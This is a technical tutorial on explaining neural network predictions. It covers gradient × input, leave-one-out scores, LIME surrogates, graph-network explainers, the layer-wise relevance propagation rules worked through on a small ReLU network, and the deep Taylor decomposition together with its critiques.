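# Explaining neural network predictions by decomposition and by local surrogates: relevance propagation, LIME and their use on graph networks

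## Background: networks, attributions and the two families of methods

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, into one or more numbers. Anyone with access to the network can inspect every step of the calculation, but there are far too many steps to read. Explanation methods therefore take one input at a time and assign each part of it, such as a region of a photograph, a share of the responsibility for the output. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods over the past decade, including two families that differ in what they need from the network. Decomposition methods use the network's internal workings to divide the output among the parts of the input. Surrogate methods do not use those workings. They run the network on many variations of one input and fit a simpler model to the outputs. The best-known decomposition method is layer-wise relevance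 propagation, and the best-known surrogate method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations).

### What a trained network computes

A network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. Explanation begins after training, when the weights and biases are fixed.

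The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called the output score or logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Decomposition methods usually explain the logit of one chosen class, while LIME in its original form explains a probability. The difference matters because the probability of "cat" falls if the logit for "dog" rises, even when the logit for "cat" has not changed.

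A network with two inputs and no biases is enough to show most of what follows:

h1 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

y = 2·h1 − h2

At the input x = (2, 1), the first hidden neuron gives ReLU(4 − 1) = 3 and the second gives ReLU(2 + 1) = 3, so the output is y = 2·3 − 3 = 3. The input x1 raises the output through h1 and lowers it through h2, so any single score for x1 has to combine two opposing effects. Such opposing effects also make real networks hard to explain.

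### Scoring the parts of an input

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, describes explaining a prediction as presenting text or images that show how the parts of an input relate to the model's output. In its example of a model that predicts flu, the explanation lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it, and a doctor can compare that list with medical knowledge. The paper also cites a case in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis in both the training and the validation data. Accuracy figures would not reveal such a flaw, but a list of influential inputs with "patient ID" near the top would. A high score for "headache" means only that the model's output depended on that entry, whether or not headaches are a symptom of flu.

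An *attribution* gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) define this formally in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. For an input with N features and a chosen output neuron, an attribution method returns N real numbers, positive where a feature supports the output and negative where it suppresses it. The definition does not specify what "contributed" means, and most of the disagreement between methods arises because they define it differently.

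One way starts from the derivative of the output with respect to each input, which measures how fast the output changes when that input changes a little. On its own the derivative ignores how much of the input is present. Ancona and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts total capital after ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, which makes the second investment look dominant. Suppose, though, that someone puts 1,000 into the first and 50 into the second. The first then supplies 1,050 of the final capital and the second only 500. Multiplying each input by its derivative gives exactly these figures, and the resulting attribution goes by the name *gradient × input*:

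score of input i = xi · (∂f/∂xi)

The derivative and the product measure different things. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) shows the difference on a photograph of a scooter. Scores based on derivatives alone highlight parts of the empty street, because painting scooter-like shapes there would raise the "scooter" score. The network does respond this way, but that doesn't explain the score this photograph received.

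The *leave-one-out score* measures the effect of an input part more directly. It is the output on the full input minus the output with that part deleted or set to a baseline value, often zero. In the investment example it again gives 1,050 and 500. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) explains that the two approaches agree there because gradient × input is a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero, and a first-order estimate is exact for a linear function.

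For nonlinear models, gradient × input and leave-one-out scores can disagree completely. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) discusses the one-input function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2 the output is 1 and the ReLU is inactive, so the derivative is zero and gradient × input gives x a score of zero. Setting x to zero, however, lowers the output to 0, so the leave-one-out score is 1. Researchers call this saturation, meaning that the input has already had its full effect and small changes to it no longer affect the output.

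Leave-one-out scores are slow to compute because every input part needs its own run of the network. Ancona and colleagues note that elaborate versions can take hours for a single image. The method also needs a baseline value to replace the removed part. For images this is usually a black pixel, but the network may have learned to respond to black. The scores also depend on the size of the removed part. When Ancona and colleagues covered an image with grey squares of different sizes, only the larger squares produced a map that focused on the main subject.

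Leave-one-out scores can also count the same output twice. For example, f(x1, x2) = x1·x2 equals 1 at the point (1, 1). Setting either input to zero reduces the output to 0, so each input gets a score of 1, and the scores add up to 2. Each score correctly measures the effect of removing one input, but the scores cannot be treated as shares of the output.

Decomposition methods insist on shares. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, give every neuron a *relevance*, its share of the output score, and require the shares in each layer to have the same total:

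f(x) = sum of relevance in the last hidden layer = … = sum of relevance over the inputs

This requirement is called *conservation*. It rules out double counting but does not ensure that a decomposition is meaningful, as Bach and colleagues point out with a counterexample. Suppose two inputs add +5 and −2 to a linear score of 3. The obvious split is 5 and −2, but dividing the 3 in proportion to the absolute sizes of these contributions gives about 2.14 and 0.86. Both splits conserve the total, yet the second credits an input with supporting a score that it reduced. Conservation therefore checks only the total, and a decomposition method needs further rules to divide that total among the inputs.

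Whether gradient × input conserves the output depends on the biases. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that in a ReLU network without biases the scores add up to the output exactly, because scaling the input by a positive number scales the output by the same number. In the small network above, for example, doubling the input from (2, 1) to (4, 2) doubles y from 3 to 6, so the two scores at (2, 1) must total 3. Biases break this proportionality and leave a remainder that belongs to no input. In the saturated example, the entire output of 1 is remainder. The function does not have to be linear, since the small network is not linear and its scores still add up to the output. Sarpong and Commey (2026) are therefore too strict when they state in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that gradient × input is complete (their word for adding up to the output) only when the function is linear.

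Srinivas and Fleuret also show that the problem with biases extends beyond any one formula. A ReLU network is linear within each region of input space where the same neurons stay active. It seems reasonable to want scores that depend only on the linear function for that region, and that also let one recover the output given the input. No method that returns one score per input can meet both requirements in general, because a linear function of D inputs has D weights and a bias, and D scores cannot encode all D + 1 values.

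### Taking the network apart or imitating it

A decomposition method first runs the network as usual and records the activation of every neuron. It then works backwards from the output, using a propagation rule to divide each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed into it. One forward and one backward pass give scores for all the inputs. The method uses no random sampling, so repeating it with the same rule gives the same scores. However, the user needs access to the weights and activations, and has to choose a suitable rule for each type of layer. Samek and colleagues, who helped develop relevance propagation, concede that no single rule works equally well for all models and datasets.

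A surrogate method needs only the network's outputs. It sends altered versions of the input to the network, records the outputs, and fits a model simple enough to read, such as a weighted sum of a few words or image patches. The same procedure works on a neural network, a forest of decision trees, or a commercial system that reveals only its outputs. The idea is older than LIME. In the 1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* described how to query a trained network and use its outputs to build a decision tree that imitated it. The trees approximated the whole network rather than one prediction, and agreed with it on about 86% to 96% of test cases across four tasks.

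As those percentages suggest, a surrogate can be wrong about the network because it is a separate model. Where the two disagree, the surrogate's weights or branches describe a computation that the network did not perform. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the network is highly non-linear even close to the input, a faithful linear explanation may not exist. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate matches the network on the sampled inputs and reporting the result to the user. A decomposition cannot fail in quite this way, because it works on the network's own activations, but its rule can still divide a real quantity misleadingly, as it did in the split into 2.14 and 0.86.

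### Networks that take a graph as input

Both families were developed on images, text and tables. A graph, by contrast, is a set of *nodes*, some of them joined by *edges*. The nodes might be atoms joined by bonds in a molecule, or people joined by friendships in a social network. Each node has a list of numbers called its *features*. An *adjacency matrix* records the edges, with a 1 in row i and column j if nodes i and j share an edge and a 0 otherwise.

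A graph neural network gives each node a state, which starts out as the node's features, and revises it layer by layer. *GraphNNK* (2026) writes the revision in two steps. The *aggregate* step combines the states of a node's neighbours by a sum, mean or maximum, so that their order makes no difference. The *update* step merges the result with the node's own previous state:

new state of v = update(old state of v, aggregate(old states of v's neighbours))

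Suppose three nodes are connected in a line, A–B–C, with features 1, 2 and 4, and each layer adds the neighbours' states to the node's own. (A real network would also apply learned weights and an activation function.) After one layer the states are 3, 7 and 6. C has not yet affected A, because a single layer only combines the states of direct neighbours. After two layers A's state is 3 + 7 = 10, which includes C's 4 because B's state of 7 already included it.

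A's *computation graph* contains everything that feeds into A's final state. It is a tree with one level per layer, and here it ends in five entries, with A and B appearing twice each and C once. Their features add up to the expected total, 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 10. *GNNExplainer* (2019), which introduced one of the early explanation methods for graph networks, is based on the observation that this graph contains all the information behind the prediction at a node, so anything outside it can be ignored. However, the same node may affect the prediction through several routes in the graph, and a single score per node merges them.

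How the network uses the final node states depends on the task. In *node classification*, it makes a prediction for each node, such as the topic of each paper in a citation network. In *graph classification*, it makes one prediction for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic. To do this, it first combines all the final node states into one representation of the graph, using a pooling function that *MuGSI* (2024) calls the readout.

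Graphs complicate the idea of an input part, because an explanation may score nodes, edges, individual node features or whole substructures, and these scores need not agree. Edges are especially awkward because they are either present or absent. One cannot partly remove a bond from a molecule and watch the output, as one can by slightly darkening a pixel in an image.

The division into families used here comes from work on these networks. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, first separated methods that explain one prediction from methods that describe a model's general behaviour, of which they found a single example. They sorted the first kind into four groups:

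| Group | Where the scores come from |
|---|---|
| Gradient (or feature) methods | derivatives of the output, or values in the hidden layers |
| Perturbation methods | changes in the output when parts of the input are altered or masked |
| Decomposition methods | the output score, passed back through the layers and divided |
| Surrogate methods | a simple model fitted to the network's outputs near the input |

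Gradient × input belongs in the first row and the leave-one-out score in the second. Yuan and colleagues also recorded that all three decomposition methods in their survey need access to the network's internals, while the three surrogate methods do not.

*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) still uses the same four categories, but they overlap more than the table suggests. Ancona and colleagues proved that one common form of relevance propagation, a decomposition method, gives the same scores as gradient × input, a gradient method, when all the activation functions are ReLUs. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025), a benchmark built on chemical data, groups methods as gradient, graph-specific, perturbation and surrogate, with no separate category for decomposition. It keeps surrogates separate because their explanations are faithful to the surrogate rather than to the graph network,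 so quality may drop where the surrogate imitates the network poorly, as it can on tasks that involve rings of atoms.

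## Layer-wise relevance propagation step by step

Bach and colleagues defined layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) by a set of constraints and left the formula open. Each neuron passes a number, called a message, to every neuron that feeds into it. A neuron's relevance must equal both the sum of the messages it receives from the layer above and the sum of the messages it sends. Any scheme that meets both conditions conserves the output score and counts as LRP. Many schemes do, and they can give quite different relevance scores for the same prediction.

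### The algorithm and its basic rule

The procedure is short:

1. Run the network on the input and store every activation.
2. Choose one output neuron. Set its relevance to its own score and the relevance of all other output neurons to zero.
3. Move backwards one layer at a time. At each layer, use a propagation rule to divide every neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, then add up what each of those neurons receives.
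4. Stop at the input. The totals there are the attribution.

To find out why a network missed the correct class, one can start from that class's logit instead of the predicted class's. *Not Just a Black Box* gives a reason for starting before the final sigmoid or softmax. A sigmoid returns 0.5 when its input is zero, so starting after it would mean distributing a score of 0.5 even when the evidence sums to zero.

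The basic rule, also known as LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to what each neuron contributed in the forward pass:

R_i = Σ_j (a_i·w_ij / Σ_k a_k·w_kj) · R_j

Here a_i is the activation of neuron i in the lower layer, w_ij is the weight from i to neuron j in the layer above, and R_j is the relevance of j. The product a_i·w_ij is the amount i adds to j's sum.

In the small network from the background section, h1, h2 and y all equal 3 at the input (2, 1). The output neuron therefore has relevance 3, and h1 contributes 6 to its sum while h2 contributes −3. Since these contributions already total 3, h1 receives relevance 6 and h2 receives −3.

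One layer down, the sum of 3 at h1 consists of 4 from x1 and −1 from x2. Its relevance of 6 splits in the same proportions, so x1 gets (4/3)·6 = 8 and x2 gets (−1/3)·6 = −2. The sum at h2 consists of 2 from x1 and 1 from x2, and its relevance of −3 splits into −2 and −1. Adding up the messages gives

x1: 8 − 2 = 6

x2: −2 − 1 = −3

The total is 3, as conservation requires. Although x2 raises h2, it receives a negative message from h2 because h2 lowers the output.

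### When the basic rule equals gradient × input

The derivatives of y at this point are 2·2 − 1 = 3 for x1 and 2·(−1) − 1 = −3 for x2. Multiplying them by the inputs gives 6 and −3, the same scores that LRP produced.

A short argument shows why. Suppose that in some layer every neuron's relevance equals its activation times the derivative of the output with respect to that activation, R_j = a_j · ∂f/∂a_j. This is true at the output, where the relevance is the score itself and the derivative is 1. Writing z_j for the sum that enters neuron j, the basic rule gives the layer below

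R_i = a_i · Σ_j w_ij · (a_j / z_j) · ∂f/∂a_j

For a ReLU, the ratio a_j/z_j is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not. This ratio equals the ReLU's derivative, so the sum is the chain rule for ∂f/∂a_i. The relevance of neuron i is then a_i · ∂f/∂a_i, and the same step repeats down to the input.

Ancona and colleagues proved this equality for ReLU networks, and it holds as long as the denominator includes any bias. An earlier proof in *Not Just a Black Box* also covers max pooling. Sarpong and Commey state the result only for ReLU networks without biases, but the two methods still agree when there are biases, even though biases break conservation.

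With other activation functions, the two methods differ because LRP uses the ratio of a neuron's output to its input where the gradient uses the slope. For tanh at an input of 2, the ratio is about 0.48 and the slope only about 0.07, so a nearly saturated neuron still passes on relevance in LRP but contributes little to the gradient. The sigmoid outputs 0.5 at an input of zero, so its ratio becomes very large near zero. At an input of 0.01, the ratio is about 50 and the slope 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that this form of LRP gave no meaningful attributions in networks with sigmoid activations, and suspected that these extreme ratios were the cause.

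For ReLU networks, then, the basic rule is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input, and it has the same faults. In deep networks, the gradient can change abruptly between nearly identical inputs, a problem called shattered gradients. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues attribute the basic rule's noisy heatmaps in deep networks to this problem. They recommend the rule only for simple functions, such as the topmost layers of an image classifier.

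### Where the relevance of a bias goes

The usual version of the basic rule counts a neuron's bias in the denominator, so the bias takes a share of the relevance and that share travels no further. Adding a bias of 1 to the first hidden neuron shows the leak:

h1 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2 + 1)

At (2, 1), h1 is now 4 and the output is 2·4 − 3 = 5. The output layer assigns 8 to h1 and −3 to h2. The sum at h1 consists of 4 from x1, −1 from x2 and 1 from the bias, so its relevance of 8 splits into 8, −2 and 2. The messages from h2 are −2 and −1 as before, and the inputs again end up with 6 and −3. The output has risen from 3 to 5, but the input scores are unchanged because the bias receives the remaining 2. With a bias of −1, the output falls to 1, but the input scores still add up to 3.

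Bach and colleagues suggest that one can redistribute the bias's share among the neurons of the layer below. An equal split at h1 changes the scores to (7, −2). Leaving the bias out of the denominator instead gives about (8.67, −3.67). Both pairs add up to 5, but neither equals gradient × input any longer. Both methods restore conservation by crediting the inputs with the bias's share, which no input supplied.

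A related method called DeepLIFT avoids the leak by explaining how the output differs from its value at a reference input. It compares every activation with its value at that reference, and Koenen and Wright (2023) point out in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* that the bias cancels in the difference. The network above outputs 2 at the reference (0, 0), which leaves a difference of 3 to explain, and DeepLIFT's scores of 6 and −3 add up to this difference.

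### Rules for damping and for favouring positive contributions

Developers of LRP have proposed several alternatives to the basic rule. The table gives the share of R_j that each rule sends to neuron i, where w⁺ is max(0, w) and w⁻ is min(0, w). Any bias adds a term to the denominator, except in the two first-layer rules in the last rows.

| Rule | Share of R_j that goes to i | Usual place |
|---|---|---|
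| Basic (LRP-0) | a_i·w_ij / Σ_k a_k·w_kj | topmost layers |
| ε | a_i·w_ij / (ε + Σ_k a_k·w_kj) | fully connected layers, upper convolutional layers |
| γ | a_i·(w_ij + γ·w_ij⁺) / Σ_k a_k·(w_kj + γ·w_kj⁺) | lower convolutional layers |
| αβ | α·(a_i·w_ij)⁺ / Σ_k (a_k·w_kj)⁺ − β·(a_i·w_ij)⁻ / Σ_k (a_k·w_kj)⁻ | convolutional layers |
| z+ (α = 1, β = 0) | a_i·w_ij⁺ / Σ_k a_k·w_kj⁺ | convolutional layers |
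| w² | w_ij² / Σ_k w_kj² | first layer, inputs without bounds |
| Bounded-input (zB) | (x_i·w_ij − l_i·w_ij⁺ − h_i·w_ij⁻) / Σ_k (x_k·w_kj − l_k·w_kj⁺ − h_k·w_kj⁻) | first layer, pixels |

The **ε rule** deals with neurons whose inputs nearly cancel. If a neuron with relevance 1 receives contributions of 5 and −4.9, its sum is only 0.1, and the basic rule sends 50 to one input and −49 to the other. Adding ε = 0.1 to the sum doubles the denominator, so the messages shrink to 25 and −24.5 and half of the neuron's relevance disappears. For negative sums, ε is subtracted to keep the denominator away from zero. A neuron with a large sum loses almost no relevance. The rule therefore sacrifices some conservation to reduce the relevance passed on by neurons whose net contribution is weak, which makes the heatmap sparser. A very large ε absorbs nearly all the relevance.

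The **γ rule** (Montavon, Binder and colleagues, 2019, *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*) multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ before distributing the relevance. Setting γ = 0 gives the basic rule. As γ grows, negative contributions matter less, and in the limit the rule becomes the z+ rule, which ignores them.

The **αβ rule** treats positive and negative contributions separately. Bach and colleagues wrote it with a plus sign before β and the condition α + β = 1. Later papers reverse the sign, so the condition becomes α − β = 1. According to Samek and colleagues, α = 2 and β = 1 give sharp heatmaps in a wide range of networks and still show evidence against the prediction. The condition α − β = 1 enforces conservation only at neurons that receive both kinds of contribution, although Samek and colleagues state it without this restriction. In the small network without biases, h2 receives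 only positive contributions, so its negative term is 0/0. If we treat this term as zero, h2 passes on twice its relevance, and the final scores are (8, −8), which add up to 0 instead of 3.

The first layer needs different rules because the z+ and γ rules assume that activations are not negative. This holds after a ReLU, but inputs such as normalised pixels can be negative. The **w² rule** ignores the input values and uses only the weights. The **bounded-input rule** also uses each input's lowest and highest possible values, l_i and h_i in the table. Suppose that the z+ rule has assigned all 3 units of relevance to h1, and that both inputs can range from 0 to 3. The numerator is 2·2 = 4 for x1 and −1 + 3 = 2 for x2, so x1 receives 2 units and x2 receives 1. Although x2 lowers h1, its score is positive because its value of 1 lowers h1 less than the maximum of 3 would.

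This effect appears in real heatmaps. Montavon (2016), in *Tutorial*, applies the bounded-input rule to a classifier of handwritten digits and finds positive relevance on two strips of empty background beside a "3". Ink in those places would probably have turned the digit into an "8".

### One output, several conserving explanations

Applying the γ rule with γ = 1 to both layers of the small network doubles the positive weights. At the output, the contributions become 4·3 = 12 from h1 and −3 from h2, which sum to 9. The relevance of 3 therefore splits into (12/9)·3 = 4 for h1 and (−3/9)·3 = −1 for h2. At h1 the modified contributions are 8 from x1 and −1 from x2, so x1 gets 32/7 and x2 gets −4/7. At h2 they are 4 and 2, so x1 gets −2/3 and x2 gets −1/3. The totals are 82/21 for x1 and −19/21 for x2.

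The z+ rule is quicker to work out. Only h1 contributes positively to the output, and only x1 contributes positively to h1, so x1 receives all 3 units.

| Rule in both layers | h1 | h2 | x1 | x2 | Sum over inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | −3 | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| γ = 1 | 4 | −1 | 3.90 | −0.90 | 3 |
| γ = 10 | 3.14 | −0.14 | 3.12 | −0.12 | 3 |
| z+ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Every row conserves the output score, so conservation gives no reason to prefer one rule over another. The rules differ on whether x2 counted strongly against the output or played no part in it. Leave-one-out scores offer an outside comparison. Setting x1 to zero changes the output from 3 to −1, and setting x2 to zero changes it from 3 to 6, so these scores are 4 and −3. The basic rule matches the score for x2 but overstates x1. With γ = 1, the score for x1 is close to the leave-one-out score, but the one for x2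 is far too small in magnitude. The z+ rule misses the effect of x2 entirely.

The rules also give different attributions in a trained network. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers to forecast the Lorenz system, a set of three equations often used as an example of chaos. They compared signed attributions for 500 points. Gradient × input had a correlation of 0.95 with LRP under both the ε and γ rules. The correlation fell to 0.68 with the z+ rule, which they used only in the penultimate layer.

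Higgs and colleagues also question whether favouring positive contributions makes sense for such a task. In classification, a user often wants to see the evidence for one class. But a forecast of temperature or pressure reflects a balance of opposing processes, and a rule that gives less weight to one side misrepresents that balance. They still see a use for such rules in finding what drove an extreme event, such as a heatwave.

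### Choosing rules layer by layer

Since no rule works well everywhere, practitioners usually combine several in one backward pass. In an image classifier, they choose the rules to suit the network's structure. The lower layers are *convolutional*, meaning each neuron receives input from a small patch and the same weights apply at every position. The last few layers are often *fully connected*, where each neuron receives input from the whole previous layer.

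Montavon applies a typical combination to VGG-16, a widely used image classifier with 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers:

- The fully connected layers at the top use the basic rule.
- The upper convolutional layers use the ε rule, with ε set to a quarter of the typical size of the sums in that layer.
- The lower convolutional layers use the γ rule with γ = 0.25.
- The first layer uses the bounded-input rule, with the darkest and brightest possible pixel values as the bounds.

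For a photograph that the network classifies as "castle" with a logit of about 11, the heatmap shows the outline of the castle as positive. A traffic sign and a roof at the left edge are negative.

Samek, Arras and colleagues explain why rules are combined in this way. Stacked convolutional layers are so nonlinear that it is hard to separate a single pixel's positive and negative effects. Favouring positive contributions spreads relevance over groups of neighbouring pixels, which they consider more practical. This is less necessary near the output, where the ε rule removes noise while keeping negative evidence. They also justify most of the rules by a Taylor expansion at each neuron. Sarpong and Commey's survey assigns the γ rule to the upper layers, which contradicts the advice of Samek, Arras and colleagues, who developed the method.

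Advice on which rule to use still rests more on experience than on theory, and it varies between tasks. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, Samek, Arras and colleagues suggest trying the z+ rule in every hidden layer, partly because it has no parameter to set. They concede that its heatmaps are not selective enough on ordinary image classifiers, but it did better than a mixture of rules on a network that answers questions about images. The ε rule worked well for a convolutional text classifier. Where explanation quality can be measured objectively, they recommend searching over combinations of rules.

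In applied work, the choice of rules has become fairly routine. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the ε rule with ε = 1 in the fully connected layer and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers. The software library Zennit offers ready-made combinations such as "EpsilonPlusFlat", which applies the ε rule to fully connected layers and the z+ rule to convolutional ones. In the first layer, it uses a "flat" rule that divides each neuron's relevance equally among its inputs. Because the scores depend on the rules, anyone who reports an LRP heatmap needs to state the rule used in each layer.

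### Pooling and batch normalisation

Image networks also contain *pooling* layers, which shrink the image by replacing each small block of activations with one number. Average pooling is a weighted sum with equal positive weights, so the ordinary rules apply to it.

Max pooling keeps only the largest activation, and the developers of LRP have handled it in two ways. Samek, Arras and colleagues use a winner-take-all rule, which sends all the relevance to that activation. Montavon's tutorial follows the 2019 overview and treats the layer as average pooling during the backward pass. If a block contains activations of 3 and 1 and the pooled neuron has relevance 6, the winner-take-all rule assigns 6 and 0, while the average-pooling rule assigns 4.5 and 1.5. Only the winner-take-all rule preserves the equality with gradient × input, because a slight change in the smaller activation would not change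 the maximum.

*Batch normalisation* rescales a neuron's sum using averages from the training data. After training, the scaling is a fixed multiplication and addition, so it can be merged into the neighbouring layer. If normalisation turns the sum z into s·z + t, and z is a weighted sum with weights w and bias b, the merged layer has weights s·w and bias s·b + t. The network's outputs stay the same, and LRP has one fewer type of layer to handle. The merged bias still absorbs relevance, as any bias does.

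The rules above do not cover layers that multiply two activations. Long short-term memory networks, which process sequences, multiply a signal by a "gate" between 0 and 1. Samek, Arras and colleagues report that the best approach for standard versions of these networks is to give all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. The attention layers of transformers also multiply activations and need their own rules.

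### What the procedure costs

Montavon's tutorial gives code that handles each layer in four steps. The code computes each upper neuron's sum z_j, divides the neuron's relevance by that sum to get s_j = R_j / z_j, passes these ratios back through the weights to get c_i = Σ_j w_ij·s_j, and multiplies each c_i by the lower neuron's activation to get R_i = a_i·c_i. At the output of the small network without biases, z = 3, s = 3/3 = 1 and c = (2, −1), so the hidden neurons get relevances of 6 and −3, as before.

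The third step is the same operation that training software uses to compute gradients, so existing libraries can handle most of the computation. Ancona and colleagues implemented the ε rule with a few lines of code that replace the slope of each activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. The γ rule requires an extra pass through each layer with modified weights, and the bounded-input rule needs three sets of sums instead of one, but only in the first layer.

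The total computation for LRP is of the same order as one ordinary backward pass, however many parts the input has. VGG-16 performs about 15.5 billion multiply-and-add operations to classify one 224 × 224-pixel image. Computing a leave-one-out score for every pixel would require repeating those operations 50,176 times. Samek, Arras and colleagues report that LRP can produce hundreds of explanations per second on a graphics processor. Each backward pass explains one output neuron, so comparing the evidence for two classes takes two backward passes, but both can use the same stored activations from the forward pass.

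## Deriving the rules: Taylor expansion and other decompositions

Many propagation rules satisfy conservation, and Bach and colleagues relied mostly on heuristics to choose theirs. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), Montavon, Bach and colleagues tried to derive rules from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point using its value and slopes there. The journal version appeared in 2017, and later papers often cite it as the theoretical foundation of LRP.

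For a whole network f, the idea is to find a *root point* x̃, an input close to x at which the output is zero, and to expand f around it:

f(x) = Σ_p (∂f/∂x_p at x̃) · (x_p − x̃_p) + higher-order terms

Each term in the sum is the score of one pixel. If the photograph shows a building, a good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred and everything else unchanged. Finding such a point in a deep network requires a slow search that may fail. When Montavon and colleagues tried this approach on images of handwritten digits, the pixel scores also added up to much less than the output. They therefore replaced the single expansion with a small one for each neuron.

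### Root points for a single neuron

Consider a hidden neuron j whose relevance equals its activation, and whose bias is zero or negative:

R_j = max(0, Σ_i x_i·w_ij + b_j)

To find a root, start at the input x and move in some direction v until the sum reaches zero. The root is x̃ = x − t·v, with t = R_j / Σ_k v_k·w_kj. The slope of R_j with respect to x_i is w_ij, so the first-order term for input i is w_ij·(x_i − x̃_i) = w_ij·t·v_i. Substituting t gives

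R_i = (v_i·w_ij / Σ_k v_k·w_kj) · R_j

Every search direction therefore gives a propagation rule, and the shares always add up to R_j.

The z+ rule follows when the inputs come from an earlier ReLU layer and so cannot be negative. The root should not have negative coordinates either. One way to ensure this is to shrink only the inputs with positive weights, so that v_i = x_i where w_ij > 0 and v_i = 0 elsewhere. Once those inputs reach zero, only negative contributions and the bias remain, so the sum must have reached zero on the way. Putting this v into the formula gives the z+ rule, x_i·w_ij⁺ / Σ_k x_k·w_kj⁺.

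If the inputs can take any value, the nearest root lies in the direction of the weights themselves. Setting v_i = w_ij gives w_ij² / Σ_k w_kj², the w² rule. For the neuron h1 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2) at the input (2, 1), where h1 = 3, the choices work out as follows:

| Rule | Direction v | Root point | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z+ | (2, 0) | (0.5, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| w² | (2, −1) | (0.8, 1.6) | 2.4 | 0.6 |
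| Basic | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 4 | −1 |
| Bounded-input, range 0 to 3 | (2, −2) | (1, 2) | 2 | 1 |

All four points are roots. Montavon and colleagues prefer roots that are close to the input and within the range of possible inputs. For a network with one hidden layer whose activations are summed, they prove that the z+, w² and bounded-input rules conserve the output and never give a negative score. They consider non-negative scores desirable because they assume that the image contains no evidence against the detected object.

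### What the theory requires of stacked layers

In a deeper network, a neuron's relevance no longer equals its activation. Montavon and colleagues write the relevance as the activation times a factor that depends on the layers above. They argue that this factor changes only weakly with the activations below and treat it as a constant. The constant then cancels out of the formula, and the single-neuron rules apply at every layer. They also tried training a small model to predict the relevance, which gave digit heatmaps of similar quality. For large image classifiers, they used the version that needs no training, with the z+ rule in every layer but the first.

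The factor is not constant even in the small network with y = 2·h1 − h2 and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2). Under the z+ rule, h1 receives the whole output y, so the factor is y/h1, which is 3/3 = 1 at (2, 1) but 0/1 = 0 at (1, 1). Treating it as constant changes the explanation at (2, 1). Expanding y at its own nearest root, (1.5, 1.5), gives each input a score of 1.5. With a constant factor, the scores are 2.4 and 0.6, and the root is (0.8, 1.6), where y is actually −2.4.

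Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, examine the problem in general. Because a ReLU network is linear only region by region, a first-order expansion is exact only if the root and the input lie in the same region. Outside it the slopes may be quite different, and nothing bounds the error. They prove four results:

- Expanding layer by layer does not enlarge the set of permissible roots. At any layer, the root must still lie in the linear region of the remaining network, from that layer to the output.
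- If the roots stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the scores reduce to the gradient multiplied by the difference between input and root, plus any relevance at the root. With a root at zero that has no relevance, this is gradient × input.
- If the roots move with the input, the scores in the layer below also depend on how fast they move.
- Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function removes the linear regions but adds a higher-order derivative with each layer, so a network of n layers involves derivatives of order n.

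The second result undermines a main reason for the method, which was to be more stable than the gradient. The third makes the scores depend on a choice that the theory doesn't constrain. Suppose a neuron with one input a has relevance w·(a − ã(a)), where ã(a) is the root chosen for that input. Computing relevance for the layer below requires the slope of this expression, which is w·(1 − ã′(a)). Choosing the root for the actual input doesn't determine ã′(a), so the user can give the slope almost any value.

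Sixt and Landgraf infer from their formula that the theory can justify virtually any explanation. This applies to the theory in its most general form. If every root must also bring the relevance to zero, as Montavon and colleagues intend, the total is fixed and only the way it is split can vary. But an explanation is meant to provide that split, and the four rows of the table above give different splits even for a single neuron.

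They also correct a smaller claim by Montavon and colleagues, who required biases of zero or below so that the origin would be a root. For ReLU(x − 1), the output at the origin is zero, but so is the slope, so an expansion around the origin accounts for none of the output of 2 at x = 3. The nearest root, x = 1, works if one uses the slope just above it, where the ReLU is active.

Sixt and Landgraf tested whether the usual rules meet this requirement by computing the root points explicitly in an untrained network with random weights and three layers of ten neurons. For 1,000 random inputs, they checked whether the gradient was the same at the input and at the root, which is necessary for the two to share a linear region. None of the four rules passed every time, and under one of them only 38.7% of the roots passed. Some roots produced the same output as the original input, so they could not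 explain that output. This counterexample refutes a general guarantee, but it does not measure how large the resulting errors are in trained networks. Sixt and Landgraf expect larger networks to do worse, since the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth.

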